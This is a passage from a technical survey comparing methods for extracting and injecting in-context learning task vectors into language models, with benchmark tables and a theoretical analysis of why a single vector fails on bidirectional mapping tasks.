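Noise in the choice of heads is one possible cause of the instability. Suppose a head's causal effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Its average over 25 prompts has a standard error of 2 points, while its average over 18 tasks with 25 prompts each has a standard error of about 0.5. The best head in GPT-J has an average effect of 5.3 points, so 25 prompts might be enough to find a head like that. On detoxification, even the top 20 heads had a low total effect, so a ranking based on 25 prompts could be mostly noise. However, Brumley and colleagues varied the number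 of shuffled-label prompts in preliminary tests and saw no significant effect on performance, so the instability may have another cause.

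## Which estimator does best on the same tasks, and when do they all fail?

Several groups have compared estimators, each using one set of models and tasks for all the estimators it tested. Function vectors rank first in one comparison and close to last in another. The groups chose different kinds of task and scored answers differently, and these choices strongly affect the ranking.

### Word tasks and behavioural tasks

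Brumley and colleagues compared function vectors with in-context vectors on four word tasks (antonyms, synonyms, capitals and capitalization) and two behavioural tasks (detoxification and positive sentiment). Function vectors outperformed in-context vectors on all four word tasks, whether the prompt was zero-shot, had three shuffled-label demonstrations or was a natural sentence. In-context vectors generally improved zero-shot accuracy on these tasks, but by less.

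In-context vectors did best on both behavioural tasks. The function vector for positive sentiment did worse than using no vector, though it left the text almost as fluent (generation entropy fell from 3.52 to 3.45).

How well a function vector works on a task seems to depend on how strongly individual attention heads affect the answer. For each task, Brumley and colleagues summed the average causal effects of the 20 top-ranked heads. The total was high for capitals, where the function vector worked well, and low for detoxification, where it didn't. They suggest that a few attention heads can carry a precise word mapping but not a broad change in behaviour.

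The low totals could also come from the measure, which only counts changes in the probability of the reference answer. A country has one capital, but a polite version of a sentence can begin in many ways, so a head could make the text more polite without making the reference answer much more probable. The correlation is also based on only six tasks with different measures of success, so we can't use it to tell which explanation is right.

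### Eight classification datasets

Kwon and colleagues tested five estimators on eight classification datasets, including news topics, film reviews, hate speech and question types. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B with 30 demonstrations:

| Method | Accuracy | Share of few-shot gain recovered | Extraction time | Time per query | Queries needed to save time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 63.48% | – | – | 0.022 s | – |
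| I2CL, default coefficients | 66.42% | 15% | 1.3 s | 0.025 s | 7 |
| Function vector | 66.75% | 17% | 199.0 s | 0.061 s | 1,225 |
| State vector | 70.37% | 36% | 27.8 s | 0.029 s | 143 |
| Last-token task vector | 70.75% | 38% | 27.8 s | 0.024 s | 139 |
| Linear task vector | 75.46% | 62% | 42.7 s | 0.023 s | 212 |
| Demonstrations in the prompt | 82.66% | – | – | 0.224 s | – |

The last column divides the extraction time by the time that the vector saves on each query, compared with prompting.

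The linear task vector does best but still leaves more than a third of the few-shot gain unrecovered. It also has the highest average on the other four models tested, where it recovers from 61% of the gain on Qwen 3 8B to 85% on Llama 2 13B. State vectors come second on all four. Function vectors and uncalibrated I2CL rank lowest on every model.

Results on individual datasets differ somewhat from the averages. On Llama 3.1 8B, the linear task vector has its largest lead on DBPedia, which has 14 categories. It scores 93.4% there, compared with 83.2% for the next best vector.

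The linear task vector lowers Qwen 3 8B's accuracy on one set of film reviews from 92.4% to 86.7%, whereas demonstrations raise it slightly, to 93.3%. When demonstrations change the predictions so little, errors in the fitted shift can easily outweigh its benefit.

### Where the time goes

Most of the extraction time for last-token and state vectors probably goes into choosing a layer. Testing 32 layers on 32 labelled examples requires 1,024 short runs, which would take about 24 seconds at 0.024 seconds each. Anyone who already knows a good layer could save nearly all of that time.

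Function vectors take the longest to extract because the method requires scoring attention heads, but the time per task falls if several tasks share one ranking of heads. Their queries may be slow because of the implementation, since adding one vector at one layer takes almost no computation.

The time for I2CL doesn't include calibration, which took one or two minutes for Llama 2 7B in the original experiments. If calibration took 90 seconds here, I2CL would save time only after about 460 queries, rather than 7.

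These comparisons also appear to assume that the model processes the demonstrations again for every query. If it kept their activations in memory, prompting would be faster, and each vector would have to be used on more queries before it saved time overall.

### I2CL with calibration

Kwon and colleagues left I2CL uncalibrated in the main comparison so that no method used gradient descent, which put it at a disadvantage. They also ran I2CL with its original tuning procedure:

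| Model | I2CL, default | I2CL, calibrated | Linear task vector | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62.9% | 68.8% | 77.6% | 84.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 70.8% | 74.0% | 79.6% | 85.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 62.6% | 77.2% | 71.2% | 75.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 60.4% | 80.3% | 79.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.4% | 71.8% | 75.5% | 82.7% |

(The published averages for calibrated I2CL on Qwen 3 8B and Llama 2 13B don't match the scores on the individual datasets, so the table uses the averages of those scores.)

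Calibration adds 3 to 20 points, and I2CL then beats the linear task vector on both Llama 2 models. On Llama 3.1 8B, I2CL recovers 44% of the few-shot gain with calibration, up from 15% without it, which puts it ahead of every extracted vector in the main comparison.

Much of I2CL's lead on Llama 2 7B comes from Subj, a dataset of subjective and objective sentences. Demonstrations score 54.5% on Subj, and the linear task vector scores 50.3% because it reproduces the demonstrations' effect. I2CL scores 81.6% because its calibration uses the correct labels. Without Subj, its lead over the linear task vector shrinks from 6 points to about 2.4.

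The reason I2CL does worse on the newer models is less clear. On Llama 3.1 8B, calibration even lowers accuracy on the hate speech dataset from 60.6% zero-shot to 50.1%. The tuning procedure may suit the Llama 2 family better, since its developers tested it mainly on Llama 2 7B.

### Vectors compared with instructions

A user who can describe a task may not need a vector. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) compared vectors with ordinary prompts on a task about 46 roughly round objects. The model had to choose which of two objects was more similar to a third, in either size or kind. For example, an orange is closer to a tennis ball in size and to a pumpkin in kind.

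They tested these methods on Gemma 2 (9B and 27B) and Qwen 2.5 14B:

- an instruction that named size or kind;
- a prompt with solved examples;
- a last-token task vector from a prompt with 14 solved examples, which replaced the hidden state at the layer with the highest accuracy;
- a difference vector, computed by subtracting the last-token state after examples of one judgment from the state after examples of the other;
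- a single feature from a sparse autoencoder, on Gemma 2 9B only.

Prompting was more accurate than the other methods on both judgments, size and kind, in all three models. Task vectors were slightly more accurate than difference vectors on size in every model, but difference vectors were more accurate on kind in two models and about the same in the third. The autoencoder feature was more accurate than both types of vector on size, but not on kind.

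Studdiford and colleagues also used the judgments to build a map of how similar the objects were, and compared it with a map built from human judgments. When objects were judged by kind, prompting produced a map closer to the human one than the other methods did. When they were judged by size, prompting had no reliable advantage, even though its answers were more accurate.

The instruction has an advantage here because it names the property to compare, while a vector depends on what the model infers from examples, so the prompt with solved examples is a fairer comparison. Each vector also came from a single prompt or pair of prompts, and averaging over several might have improved the vectors.

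### Why do the rankings disagree?

The order can change even within one paper. Kwon and colleagues also tested the estimators on regression, where each input is a list of six random numbers and Llama 3.1 8B has to write out a weighted sum of them. The last-token task vector, the best of the extracted vectors on classification, now came last. These are the mean squared errors:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
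| Demonstrations | 3.97 |
| Linear task vector | 5.13 |
| Function vector | 5.23 |
| I2CL, default coefficients | 5.29 |
| State vector | 5.35 |
| Last-token task vector | 5.97 |

These errors are all large. The inputs and weights have a variance of 1, so the sum of six products has a variance of 6, and always answering zero would give an error of about 6. The last-token vector is hardly better than that. In a second regression task, which uses a nonlinear function, always answering zero should give an error of about 3, which is lower than the error with demonstrations (3.33) or with any of the vectors.

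The gap between word tasks and classification is more informative. On Todd and colleagues' word tasks, GPT-J starts at 5.5%, so a vector can gain a lot just by making the model give the right kind of answer. Kwon and colleagues compare only the probabilities of the permitted labels, so Llama 3.1 8B starts at 63% and a vector gains nothing by making all of those labels more likely. If a function vector mainly supplies the form of the answer, it will do well on the word tasks and badly on classification.

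Cai and colleagues got only 22.5% with a last-token vector on Llama 2 7B, while Kwon and colleagues got 65.8%. The same difference in scoring might explain this gap, since Cai and colleagues' test seems to have allowed other answers, but the two groups also used different collections of datasets.

Todd and colleagues drop the queries that the model gets wrong with demonstrations, and this filter can raise a vector's score a lot. Suppose the model answers 60 of 100 queries correctly with demonstrations, and a vector gets 45 of those 60 right plus 5 of the other 40. The vector scores 75% with the filter and 50% without it. But the filter doesn't necessarily change how methods rank when they are tested on the same queries.

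The function vectors in Kwon's comparison may also have been weaker than they should have been. Kwon and colleagues averaged over only 20 trials and used 10 heads, whereas Todd and colleagues used 20 heads for Llama 2 7B, which has as many heads as Llama 3.1 8B, and 50 for Llama 2 13B. This might partly explain why function vectors recover only 4% of the few-shot gain on Llama 2 13B.

Brumley and colleagues tuned only the in-context vectors for each task. Function vectors still did better on word tasks, so that result is fairly convincing. The better results of in-context vectors on behavioural tasks are less certain, especially because function vectors would have done better at a different layer.

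The linear task vector's lead in the classification tests is partly due to unequal access to data. When all methods could use the same 256 queries, its lead over the next best method fell from 4.7 to 2.9 points. It still came first, even though it didn't use the labels.

Finally, most of these comparisons come from researchers introducing their own method, which usually wins. This can happen without bias, because researchers know best how to tune their own method and are likely to pick tasks that suit it. Brumley et al. and Studdiford et al. tested only existing methods, so their comparisons are more independent but much narrower.

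### Can one vector act like several demonstrations?

A task vector can fail because the estimator missed something a better one would capture, or because the task needs more than one vector. The first explanation is often right. For example, on the seven tasks used to test learned task vectors, a vector trained at a single layer beat both the extracted vectors and prompting with eight demonstrations.

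Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), though, argue in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that the limit on some tasks comes from using only one vector. They conjecture that an injected vector acts like a single demonstration, formed as a weighted sum of the real ones.

Their theory uses a simplified transformer without softmax or MLPs. Each task is a matrix $W$, and each demonstration consists of an input $x_i$ and its output $y_i = Wx_i$. Leaving out a constant, the best single attention layer predicts

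$$\hat y = \Big(\sum_i y_i x_i^\top\Big) x = \sum_i (x_i \cdot x)\, y_i$$

The outputs of demonstrations whose inputs resemble the query therefore count for more.

Dong and colleagues then place an arrow token between each input and output. They prove that the training loss has critical points (where its gradient is zero) at which the first layer stores a weighted sum of the demonstrations at each arrow:

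$$x_v = \sum_i \beta_i x_i, \qquad y_v = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$$

If we inject this state into a zero-shot prompt, the next layer has only one demonstration to work with and predicts

$$\hat y = (x_v \cdot x)\, y_v$$

The matrix in this prediction, $y_v x_v^\top$, has rank one, so its output is a multiple of $y_v$ for every query.

The proof assumes normally distributed inputs and tasks, a separate position marker for each token, and weights that process inputs, outputs and positions separately. Training also doesn't necessarily reach a given critical point. However, the small linear transformers that Dong and colleagues trained had weights with the predicted structure, and injecting a task vector into them worked about as well as one demonstration.

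### A task that needs two directions

The limit should show up in tasks that combine a mapping with its reverse, which Dong and colleagues call bijection tasks. For example, the model might have to turn lower-case letters into capitals and capitals into lower-case letters:

a → A, B → b, c → C, D →

To see the problem, let "a" be (1, 0) and "A" be (0, 1), with the demonstrations a → A and A → a. If the vector gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2, then $x_v$ is (0.8, 0.2) and $y_v$ is (0.2, 0.8). A second vector with the weights reversed has $x_v$ = (0.2, 0.8) and $y_v$ = (0.8, 0.2). The predictions are:

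| Query | Both demonstrations | First vector only | Both vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0, 1), so "A" | (0.16, 0.64), so "A" | (0.32, 0.68), so "A" |
| A | (1, 0), so "a" | (0.04, 0.16), so "A" | (0.68, 0.32), so "a" |

The first vector alone gives "A" for both queries, so it gets only one right. Using both vectors solves the task because the sum of their matrices has rank two.

Changing the weights of a single vector can't solve a task that maps $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $x$, unless $y = x$ or $y = -x$. A rank-one matrix sends every input to a multiple of one vector $u$, so $x$ and $y$ must both be multiples of $u$, and $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying the matrix twice multiplies $x$ by $c^2$ and must return $x$, so $c$ is 1 or −1.

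Dong and colleagues tested this on LLaMA 7B with ten demonstrations and last-token task vectors. These are some of the results:

| Task | One direction, demonstrations | One direction, vector | Both directions, demonstrations | Both directions, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case and upper case | 100% | 91% | 100% | 55% |
| English and Spanish | 92% | 88% | 64% | 43% |
| Present tense and "-ing" form | 99% | 95% | 80% | 41% |
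| Present and past tense | 98% | 91% | 52% | 33% |
| Singular and plural | 88% | 78% | 76% | 51% |

Across all eight pairs of mappings, accuracy on one-way tasks averaged 92% with demonstrations and 85% with the vector. On the combined tasks, it averaged 69% with demonstrations and 42% with the vector. Demonstrations also did much worse on many of the combined tasks, so the vector isn't responsible for the whole drop. The letter task shows the vector's own failure most clearly because demonstrations still scored 100%. With the vector, the model usually produced the right letter but didn't reliably get the case right.

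Copying and antonyms were the two exceptions. The vector scored 98% on copying and 73% on antonyms, while demonstrations scored 100% and 83%. Dong and colleagues explain this by treating copying as $y = x$ and antonyms as $y = -x$.

### Does rank explain the failure?

If we apply the rank argument literally to a language model, it rules out tasks that the vector can do. A rank-one matrix sends "a" and "b" to multiples of the same vector, so it shouldn't be able to produce both "A" and "B". Yet the vector scores 91% on turning lower-case letters into capitals. The exceptions have the same problem, because a rank-one matrix can copy one letter, but copying 26 unrelated letters requires a much higher rank. The later layers of LLaMA 7B must therefore do more with the vector than the simplified model does.

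The dummy query may also explain the low scores. In the letter prompt above, the last arrow follows a capital "D". The model may already have computed that this query needs a lower-case answer, in which case the saved state would contain "change to lower case" rather than the full rule. Injecting that state would give the wrong case for about half of the queries. The estimator would then have failed, even though a vector for the full rule might still exist.

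We could test this explanation by checking whether the errors change when the dummy query is "d" instead of "D". We could also train one vector on both directions. If that vector succeeded, the limit would come from extraction rather than from using one vector. If it failed, the case that one vector can't handle both directions would be much stronger, though the training might have failed for other reasons.

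Dong and colleagues' other results on language models are consistent with the conjecture but don't prove it. A map of which tokens influence the answer shows that the last arrow token draws on all the demonstrations' outputs just before the layer where injection works best. Later demonstrations also affect the vector more than earlier ones, as the theory predicts for models in which tokens can't attend to later ones.

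### Injecting a vector at every arrow

As a remedy, Dong and colleagues put some real demonstrations back in the prompt and replace the hidden state at every arrow, not just the last. A prompt with four demonstrations has five arrows, so it needs five vectors, each from a separate ten-shot prompt. These are the results on bijection tasks for LLaMA 13B:

| Demonstrations in the prompt | No vector | Vector at the last arrow | Vector at every arrow |
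|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 50.7% | – |
| 1 | 44.8% | 60.4% | 61.8% |
| 2 | 56.5% | 62.4% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 62.2% | 66.5% | 68.1% |
| 4 | 67.2% | 70.4% | 72.5% |

The extra vectors raise accuracy by only 1.3 to 2.1 points. Adding one real demonstration to the prompt helps much more, raising accuracy with a single vector from 50.7% to 60.4%. The small gain from extra vectors is at most weak evidence that low rank isn't the main problem, because vectors from similar prompts may be nearly identical and so barely increase the rank.

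The remedy also loses some of the efficiency that makes task vectors useful, because the model has to process demonstrations again. The comparison with ordinary prompting is uneven too, since the five vectors for the four-demonstration prompt use 50 additional demonstrations.

The same experiment suggests that a vector helps more than one ordinary demonstration. Averaged over five groups of tasks, zero-shot prompts with a vector scored 72.3%, about the same as prompts with two real demonstrations (72.9%). In the later conference version, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe the vector as a representative demonstration distilled from the originals. That fits this result, since an average over ten demonstrations could well be clearer than a typical one.

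### Complex tasks and longer answers

Bijections are somewhat artificial, but Tikhonov and colleagues found signs of a similar limit in a much broader collection of 3,096 tasks. On Llama 3 8B, the performance of task vectors varied considerably with the type of task. Complex tasks relied on several vectors, each specific to a subtask, rather than one for the whole task.

For example, a model summarizing a complaint and then suggesting a reply might use different states for the two parts. A vector from the last token of the prompt could reflect the summary well but contain little about the reply. Averaging over more prompts wouldn't add the missing part if the model doesn't form it until it starts writing the reply. This is evidence about the vectors a model forms itself, so it doesn't rule out training one vector to handle both parts.

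Longer answers are also difficult for the linear task vector. Kwon and colleagues applied it to English-to-French translation, news summaries and mathematical word problems, again with Llama 3.1 8B. They tried fitting and injecting the vector only at the first word of the answer, and then at every word. (More precisely, the model writes one token at a time.) Higher scores are better:

| Task and measure | Zero-shot | First token only | Every token | Demonstrations |
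|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (BLEU) | 28.4 | 30.5 | 29.9 | 35.7 |
| Summaries (ROUGE-1) | 22.9 | 26.0 | 25.9 | 36.1 |
| Mathematics (accuracy) | 22.3% | 20.4% | 28.6% | 49.7% |

Even with the better option for each task, the vector recovers only 23% to 29% of the few-shot gain, compared with 62% on classification. On mathematics, the vector has to be applied throughout the answer, probably because the demonstrations show the model how to reason step by step. A shift that suits the first token can also harm later ones. When Kwon and colleagues fitted the matrix only to the first token but applied it at every token, accuracy on mathematics fell to 1.6%.

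The linear task vector changes with every token it is added to, so using more vectors isn't enough to solve this problem. Part of the difficulty may be that the vector is added after the last layer, so it can affect how the model processes later tokens only through the words already generated. By contrast, every layer can use the demonstrations throughout the answer.
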